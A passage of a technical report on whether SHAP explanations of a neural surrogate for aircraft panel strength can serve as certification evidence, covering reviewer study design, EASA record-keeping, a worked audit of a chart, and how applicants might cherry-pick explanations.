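Ninety-three judgements do not require 93 engineers, but 12 engineers with eight errors each would not be enough either. Some people are more suspicious than others, so eight judgements from one person contain less information than eight from different people. The number of judgements has to grow by the factor

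1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of unsafe predictions per reviewer and ρ measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 for no more alike than different people's to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.2, which is only an assumption until a pilot study provides an estimate, the numbers are as follows.

| Unsafe predictions per reviewer | Judgements needed per group | Reviewers needed per group |
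|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 93 |
| 4 | 149 | 38 |
| 8 | 224 | 28 |
| 16 | 372 | 24 |
| 32 | 670 | 21 |

Having each reviewer judge 32 errors instead of eight makes each session about four times as long and reduces each group by only seven reviewers. The study needs at least 19 reviewers in each group, however many errors each one judges.

Two groups of 28 stress engineers would be hard to find, so in the plan above every engineer works both with and without the chart and serves as their own comparison. With four unsafe predictions in each condition, about 19 engineers would be enough in total, or 20 to balance the order, assuming the chart helps everyone about equally. If it helps some engineers and misleads others, the study needs more people. Carry-over is also a risk, since an engineer who learns from the charts to look for low compression may keep doing so without them.

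If all 20 engineers judge the same eight errors, the result may depend on those eight, as it did on the apartment with three bathrooms. Researchers can reduce that risk by drawing each engineer's errors from a pool of 40 and showing every error to some engineers with the chart and to others without it. The analysis should use a mixed-effects model, which estimates the chart's effect while allowing for differences between people and between cases.

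Certifiers are harder to study than engineers because there are fewer of them and each judges a whole file of evidence, so a realistic test yields one decision per file. Suppose 24 certifiers review the same mock file, which contains a hidden fault, and 12 of them also receive an explanation. If three of the 12 without the explanation find the fault, nine of the 12 with it would have to find the fault for the difference to be statistically significant. A study this small could show how certifiers use an explanation, but it could miss all but the largest benefits.

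### Rare errors and time pressure

Eight unsafe predictions in 40 is a far higher rate than reviewers should see in practice. People who find an error in every fifth case are likely to look harder than people who find one in a hundred, so the study may overstate how often reviewers catch errors in both conditions. At a realistic rate of 1%, an engineer would have to judge 800 predictions to see eight errors, which would take about 27 hours at two minutes each.

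One solution is to spread the study over normal working days. An engineer who reviews 40 predictions a day would encounter eight planted errors in 20 days. The researchers must plant the errors in a copy of the project so that none can reach the real design. If that is too expensive, the applicant can run the short study and then test a smaller group at the realistic rate to measure how much detection falls.

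When errors are rare, false alarms also account for most of the extra simulator runs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 predictions are unsafe. Reviewers without the chart catch five of the 10 and wrongly reject 10% of the sound predictions, while reviewers with the chart catch seven and wrongly reject 15%. The chart then leads to about 52 more simulator runs and catches two more errors. If each run takes a minute, this is well worth doing. If each takes six hours, the extra runs need 13 days of computing, and the applicant should ask whether spending that time on random reruns, or on cases chosen by the network's uncertainty, would catch more errors.

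Reading the chart takes time too. Suppose it raises the detection rate from 50% to 70% but also raises the review time from two minutes per prediction to three. In a six-hour day, an engineer can review 180 predictions without the chart or 120 with it. If 1% of predictions are wrong, she would catch an average of 0.9 errors a day without the chart and 0.84 with it. If the team must review every prediction anyway, the higher detection rate is worth the extra days. If it has a fixed number of hours and reviews only a sample, it will catch slightly fewer errors with the chart. The study should therefore use the time limits that reviewers will face in practice.

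### What result would justify relying on the explanation

Even if the chart produces a statistically significant improvement in detection, the applicant has to show that the remaining safeguards can deal with the unsafe predictions reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers with the chart catch 65 of 93 unsafe predictions, or 70%, in independent judgements. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 78%, so a cautious applicant would claim a detection rate of 60%. If 1% of the predictions that reach reviewers are unsafe, about 0.4% of all the predictions reviewed would be unsafe and go undetected.

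For the chart to carry weight in a certification argument, the results should meet conditions like these, which the applicant and the authority agree on before the study:

- The improvement in detection is large enough to matter even at the lower end of its confidence interval.
- Wrong rejections stay below a limit set by the simulator time available.
- The improvement holds at a realistic error rate and working pace.
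- Reviewers do not accept more errors of any one type with the chart than without it.
- The right chart works better than a chart from another panel.
- A second group of engineers, with different errors, gets a similar result.

Such a study comes close to applying EASA's test of relevance, which is whether the recipient can use an explanation to judge if a decision is appropriate. A good result would support only the claim that reviewers with the same training, screen and time catch at least 60% of errors like those in the study. It would not cover new kinds of error, so after retraining the network, the applicant would have to check whether its errors still resemble the ones that reviewers learned to catch.

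Even if the chart raises detection from 50% to 70%, a study of this size has a one in five chance of failing to show it. If the study shows no clear improvement, the applicant should report the confidence interval, which may still include a useful benefit, and leave the chart out of the safety argument until a larger study resolves the question. Engineers can still use the chart to look for faults during development, when there are other chances to catch an error they miss.

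## Building a record that an auditor can check

In 2027, a stress engineer accepts a network's prediction that a panel has a reserve factor of only 1.03, after seeing a chart that attributes the low value mainly to shear. In 2045 the panel buckles. An investigator finds the chart in an old slide deck, but no record of the network, settings or comparison used to produce it.

An auditable explanation meets four conditions. Someone outside the team can regenerate it from the stored files. It is linked to a particular decision, with the date and the name of the person who made it. It states its limits, for instance that nobody compared it with the simulator above a certain load. An independent person has enough access to challenge it with cases that the applicant did not choose. An explanation that meets these conditions can still be wrong, but an investigator can then find the mistake.

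### The contents of the record

EASA's objective CM-01 requires applicants to apply configuration management to all the data from an AI component's life cycle. They have to identify the items, number the versions, freeze approved sets of versions, control changes, keep results reproducible, report problems, and archive everything for a defined period. As a means of compliance, EASA names the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transform the data, but not the simulator, the explanation software or the background sample. An applicant could therefore follow the list exactly and still be unable to regenerate a chart.

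The ten-item checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* fills part of that gap. It covers the model and output explained, the reference, the treatment of absent inputs, the seeds and the known failure modes. It also covers the display, because a chart of absolute values hides which loads lower the reserve factor. But the checklist is for research papers and has no entry for a simulator or for the person who relied on the result.

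The table combines the two lists and adds what they leave out. Several entries use a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one number in the file changes the code, so an auditor can quickly check whether two copies are identical.

| Entry | What to keep for the panel network | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training and test runs, how the team split them, and a hash of each file | A test case may also have been a training case |
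| Simulator | Version, mesh, material data and solver settings | A rerun gives 0.98 instead of 0.96, and nobody knows why |
| Surrogate | The frozen weights, the scaling of the inputs, the software libraries and a hash | The network returns a different reserve factor |
| Explanation software | Version, settings, the output explained, the treatment of absent inputs and the display options | The auditor explains column buckling when the chart was about shear failure |
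| Random seeds | Every seed, and a repeat run to show that the seeds work | Two runs differ, and either could be the original |
| Background sample | The cases themselves, the rule for choosing them, the date and a hash | The ranking of the loads changes |
| Tolerances | How closely a regenerated chart must match in size and order, and the limits for simulator checks | Anyone can dismiss a difference as rounding |
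| Uncertainty | The interval on each attribution and the lower bound on the reserve factor | A near tie looks like a clear ranking |
| Limits | The domain of use, known failure modes and failed checks | A later team uses the chart where it does not apply |
| Rejected alternatives | Other methods, backgrounds and surrogates that the team tried, with results and reasons | The chart may be the most flattering of 20 |
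| Reviewer decisions | Who accepted the result, what was on the screen, and any objections | Nobody knows who relied on the number, or why |
| Retention | The end date, the owner of the files and the date of the next test | The files survive but no longer run |

Recording the seed does not guarantee that the chart can be reproduced. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that KernelSHAP's seed for choosing groups of inputs had no effect when the program sampled the groups, which it must do with 26 inputs. The team should run the explanation twice before archiving it, and keep both the numbers and the procedure that produced them.

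The tolerance needs to cover the order of the inputs as well as the sizes of the attributions. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on fixed models with fresh background samples of 100 cases. For one applicant whom a model had denied credit, two runs gave top-three lists with no input in common. They also found that the ordinary distance between two sets of attributions can understate such changes in ranking.

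CM-01 requires a retention period but does not set its length. Because people can bring liability claims decades after the design work, the company should count the period from the last delivery of the aircraft type. Software from 2027 may not run on computers in 2050, so someone should restore the archive every few years and regenerate a few charts to check that it still works.

A company may also need records that it never made, for example when it wants to use a network built for early sizing as certification evidence. For models that move to a higher assurance level, EASA allows applicants to generate missing life-cycle data by reverse engineering. A company can recreate a missing test result this way, but not the reason someone accepted large errors at a few stringers in 2027. Any reason the company writes down later should carry the date it was written.

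### An audit of one chart

Suppose the panel network's output for shear failure follows a simple formula, with both loads in scaled units:

reserve factor = 1.33 − 0.20 × shear − 0.10 × compression

The panel's shear and compression are both 1, so the prediction is 1.03. For a formula like this, when each load is changed independently, a load's SHAP value is its coefficient times its value minus its background average, with the subtraction done first. The applicant's chart gives SHAP values of −0.12 for shear and −0.05 for compression. The file includes the claim that this panel's low reserve factor is mainly due to shear.

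An auditor loads the archived network and gets 1.03. She then runs the explanation program with the recorded settings and seed.

| | Average shear in the background | Average compression in the background | Average prediction | SHAP value of shear | SHAP value of compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart in the file | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.20 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Auditor's rerun | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.145 | −0.04 | −0.075 |

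Compression now ranks first, and both differences far exceed the recorded tolerance of 0.005. The hashes of the network and the explanation software match the record, but the hash of the background sample does not.

The results differ because the program draws its background from the folder of training runs, and the team had doubled the size of that folder after making the chart. They had added runs with high shear and no compression for the next version of the network, so the same seed picked different cases. When the auditor loads the archived sample instead, she gets −0.12 and −0.05. If the record had contained only "100 training cases" and the seed, she would have had two charts and no way to tell which one the engineer had seen.

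Both charts are calculated correctly. They differ because SHAP values depend on the background data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats this dependence as a failure only if the analyst leaves the baseline unstated or presents the result as the only possible one.

A faithfulness score would probably not have alerted the auditor. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compares two baselines for networks that imitate physics simulations, including one of flow through porous material. The choice of baseline did not meaningfully change the faithfulness scores, but it greatly changed the attributions for one flow case.

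No background is obviously right, either. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, data in tables rarely has a neutral reference point. An engineer could compare the panel with one that carries no load, but not with one that has zero thickness, because no such panel exists.

The applicant's claim is therefore true for one comparison but false for another. The auditor should ask for a claim that does not depend on the background, such as "one more unit of shear lowers the prediction twice as much as one more unit of compression". She can check that claim directly in the network and then in the simulator.

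The auditor should also look at the alternatives the team rejected. The ranking is ordinary evidence if a dated entry shows that the team chose the background before computing any charts. But if the team tried four backgrounds and kept the only one that put shear first, the chart is very weak evidence, even though it looks the same and can be regenerated just as well.

SHAP values vary somewhat even when nobody changes the folder, because the background cases are drawn at random. If shear has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the training data, the average of 100 random cases typically varies by 0.05 from one draw to the next, which moves the SHAP value of shear by 0.01. That is too little to reverse the order of −0.12 and −0.05, but with 26 inputs, many of the values in the middle of the list will be closer together than that. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022)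 found that SHAP ranked the most and least important inputs more reliably than those in between, and that larger samples reduced the fluctuations. With 1,000 cases, the variation in the SHAP value of shear would fall to about 0.003.

### When to redo an explanation

EASA's guidance has a table listing which objectives apply again when an applicant changes something about an approved model. The table distinguishes four kinds of change, and the examples below apply them to the panel network.

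| Change | Example for the panel network | EXP-01 and EXP-02: who needs explanations, and why | EXP-03: explanation methods | EXP-04 to EXP-09: confidence, monitoring and recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | The same predictions for a longer version of the aircraft | No change expected | Apply again | Apply again |
| Application | Predictions for wing panels | Apply again | Apply again | Apply again |
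| Development environment | Retraining with a newer version of the training software | No change expected | Apply again | Apply again |
| Inference platform | Moving the frozen network to a new server | No change expected | No change expected | Apply again |

Where EASA expects no change, the applicant can rely on the records of the previous project. CM-01 applies again in all four cases. The table also strengthens the argument that the explainability objectives cover surrogates, because it is in the part of the guidance that EASA says fully applies to surrogates.

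Keeping the old SHAP charts after retraining would be a mistake, because they describe a network that is no longer in use. Someone who reads EXP-03 literally might still keep them after confirming that SHAP remains the chosen method.

Several changes that matter for surrogates are missing from the table. It has no column for a new simulator version, extra training runs for the same task, or new explanation software, and no row for the surrogate objectives SU-01 and SU-02. An applicant could fill these gaps as follows:

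- After a change to the simulator, the charts of an unchanged network remain valid, but engineers have to repeat every comparison with the simulator, including SU-01.
- After retraining for any reason, engineers redo the charts, the simulator checks and the intervals.
- After a change to the explanation software or background sample, they redo the charts and anything that cites them. The network's test results still hold.
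- After a move to a new server, they regenerate a sample of charts and reserve factors and compare them with the stored tolerances.

EASA comes closest to the second case in its passage on transfer learning, where developers retrain an existing model for a new task. The applicant may take credit for the original model's explanations but must add to them for the retrained one. Objective RU-01 also requires an impact assessment before any reuse, covering intended behaviour, domain of use, performance and documentation. A team that inherits the panel network without its record would struggle to complete this assessment.

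### The applicant's conflict of interest

Nobody in the audit above tried to mislead anyone. But an applicant wants approval and normally chooses the explanation method, settings and cases that the certifier sees.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a setting adversarial when the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. They note that the provider chooses the explanation method and its parameters, the exact model among many of similar accuracy, and the reference data. In one of their examples, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP explained the same prediction differently for each. In another, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. An expert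 who checked only whether the explanations looked sensible could have approved the model trained on random labels.

They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot meet the aims of transparency law in adversarial settings. An examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly.

Bordt and colleagues argue that no explanation is uniquely correct, but they were writing about decisions on people, such as loans. An aircraft maker doesn't want its panels to fail, so its interests partly match the certifier's, at least until an accident puts them on opposite sides in court. The certifier can also run the simulator, whereas a bank's customer has no reference model of a fair decision. The argument is therefore weaker against a claim about what happens when shear increases, though it still applies fully to a ranking that depends on the background.

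Their advice holds in both settings, and following it takes little time when a network produces each prediction in a fraction of a second. It also leaves a use for explanation methods, because Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble these methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs the tests. For example, a certifier could compute attributions herself to decide which load cases to run in the simulator.

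Explanations can also be used to deceive auditors deliberately. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) surveys research in which post-hoc explanations made an unfair model look fair to auditors who relied on them instead of inspecting the model. The survey concludes that audits of explanations can still be useful, but that there is a limit to what any post-hoc method can guarantee. That research is about discrimination, but for the panel, an explanation might hide the model's dependence on the wrong load.

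### Selective reporting

An applicant can mislead a certifier just by leaving explanations out. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) call a counterfactual cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's true criterion. For example, the smallest change that lifts a panel from 0.96 to 1 might be a different stringer number, with the loads and dimensions unchanged. That would suggest the network has learned something odd about location. The applicant could hide this by reporting only the second-smallest change, a thicker skin, which would surprise nobody.

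Hinns and colleagues tested how easily an auditor could notice a provider breaking its own rule for choosing explanations. Their imaginary provider promised to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. The first 10 cases were consistent with the promise, but eight of the first 100 were not. If 8% of cases break the promise, an auditor who checks 10 at random has a 43% chance of finding none of them, and would need to check 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

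With different random seeds, the provider's restricted explanations needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones in 25 of 100 comparisons, so an auditor could not have recognised them by their quality scores.

A provider can also look at all the explanations, then announce whichever reasonable criterion favours the one it likes. Even an auditor with all the code, data and seeds cannot tell whether anyone ran other procedures and discarded the results. She can confirm only that the stated procedure produces the reported explanation.

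### Reducing the applicant's freedom to choose

Before anyone has seen a result, when it is most effective, the applicant can write down the method, the background sample, the criterion, the tolerances and the number of runs, and file the document with the authority. Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring the seeds in advance or combining the results from several seeds. They also recommend stating the computing budget as a number of evaluations, because a time limit allows different amounts of computation on different computers. The applicant can still change the plan later, but needs to give a dated reason.

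The auditor then needs access to the network itself. Query access is enough for her to test predictions and change one load at a time. She also needs the explanation code and the background sample to regenerate the applicant's charts, and a set number of simulator runs to check those charts against the physics. She should choose the cases herself, some at random and some where she suspects a fault.

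Recomputation is more independent if the auditor uses different software. Rerunning the same code would have reproduced the sign error that Selbæk and Hammer found in their use of LIME. For KernelSHAP on the panel network, a few dozen direct calculations of what happens when a load changes would be a good cross-check.

Two further measures make it harder to leave out results. A company can have its software log every explanation run automatically, so that a missing result leaves a gap in the sequence. Industries can agree on standard methods and settings, which Hinns and colleagues favour for high-stakes fields because they give applicants less room to choose whatever suits them. An applicant could still experiment on a computer outside the logging system, so a certifier should give more weight to tests she chose herself than to any explanation the applicant gave her.

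### Explanations in an assurance argument

A certifier usually judges the whole argument for a system, and an explanation is only a small part of that argument. In a structured assurance argument, the applicant breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence directly supports each one. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw built such an argument in *ML meets aerospace* (2024) for ADIMA, an experimental system that uses electrical measurements to identify the colour of an LED connected to an aircraft's electronics. They considered ADIMA for cabin lighting, at assurance level D, and for emergency lighting, at level A.

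Their argument uses the Overarching Properties, a framework that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. The applicant has to establish three properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the system does what its definition requires under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: any part that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

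Luettig and colleagues also mark defeaters, which are doubts that undermine a claim until somebody answers them. One is that there is no accepted measure of how much test data is enough. Another is that the developers may not have thought of every cause of unintended behaviour.

Luettig and colleagues include explanation once, under innocuity, as a sensitivity analysis that uses explainability methods to understand the network. They use it to support the claim that changes in the network do not affect performance, but a chart of important inputs provides little evidence about that. Their table matching claims to evidence lists no section of the paper for this claim, although they refer readers to an online repository for the full list.

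They also judge that EASA's explainability objectives don't apply, because ADIMA does not interact with the flight crew, although their compliance table includes EXP-04 to EXP-09. That reason holds for the objectives for end users but not for EXP-01 to EXP-09, since an investigator would still need to know why an emergency light had failed to come on.

ADIMA's tests show that an explanation might have added little. The classifier made no errors on its training and validation data, but it classified every motor and empty socket as an LED, usually with complete confidence. A second network, which detects unfamiliar inputs, caught those errors but missed a new type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one. An explanation would probably have shown the classifier using the electrical curve as intended, because the fault lay in the range of LEDs that the developers had measured.

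For the panel network, an explanation has a clearer role under innocuity. Nobody asked the network to use compression as a stand-in for shear, so the applicant has to argue that it does not do so to a harmful extent. The argument could rest on these premises:

| Premise | Evidence in the record | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation method can expose a wrong dependence | A trial on two networks, one built to depend on shear and the other on compression | The real fault is subtler than the one in the trial |
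| In the chosen cases, the network depends on shear as claimed | Charts that regenerate within tolerance | The team chose the background after seeing the results |
| The simulator responds to the loads in the same way | Reruns with one load changed at a time, including cases that the auditor chose | The cases miss a switch between buckling shapes |
| A qualified person dealt with the disagreements | Named decisions with reasons | The reviewer saw only the applicant's chart |

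The certifier can test how much an explanation contributes by removing it from the argument. In this example, only the reruns could support the conclusion on their own. The charts help mainly by showing why the engineers chose those cases to rerun.

### Quality measures and audit questions

Applicants often summarise an explanation's quality with the scores described earlier. The table pairs each score with a question that a certifier, investigator or court might ask about the panel.

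| Measure | Question | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Certifier: does the network predict shear failure from shear? | Removing shear may change little if compression takes its place |
| Faithfulness correlation | Investigator: how much did compression contribute to the 1.03? | Doubling every attribution leaves the score unchanged |
| Infidelity | Certifier: is the explanation true of the real panel? | A perfect score is possible when the network has the physics wrong |
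| Rebuilding the predictions | Court: could the company have shown a different chart? | Charts with different backgrounds can rebuild the predictions equally well |
| Max-sensitivity | Certifier: would a rerun produce the same chart? | The measure compares similar panels, not repeated runs with new seeds or backgrounds |
| Complexity and sparsity | Investigator: did the chart leave out a load that mattered? | A chart can score better by leaving it out |
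| Agreement between methods | Certifier: has anyone independent confirmed this? | The applicant may have run every method, on one network with one fault |
| Interval on an attribution | Court: how sure could the engineer be that shear mattered most? | The interval leaves out the choice of method and background |
| Comparison of slopes with the simulator | Investigator: why did the panel fail at a predicted 1.03? | The simulator may share the error, and a constant error does not affect slopes |
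| Ratings of trust | Court: was it reasonable to rely on the prediction? | People can trust a network that is wrong |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Court: would a careful engineer have noticed this error? | The result covers similar errors, reviewers and working conditions only |
| Successful regeneration | Investigator: is this the chart that the engineer saw? | A match does not show that she looked at it, or what the team discarded |
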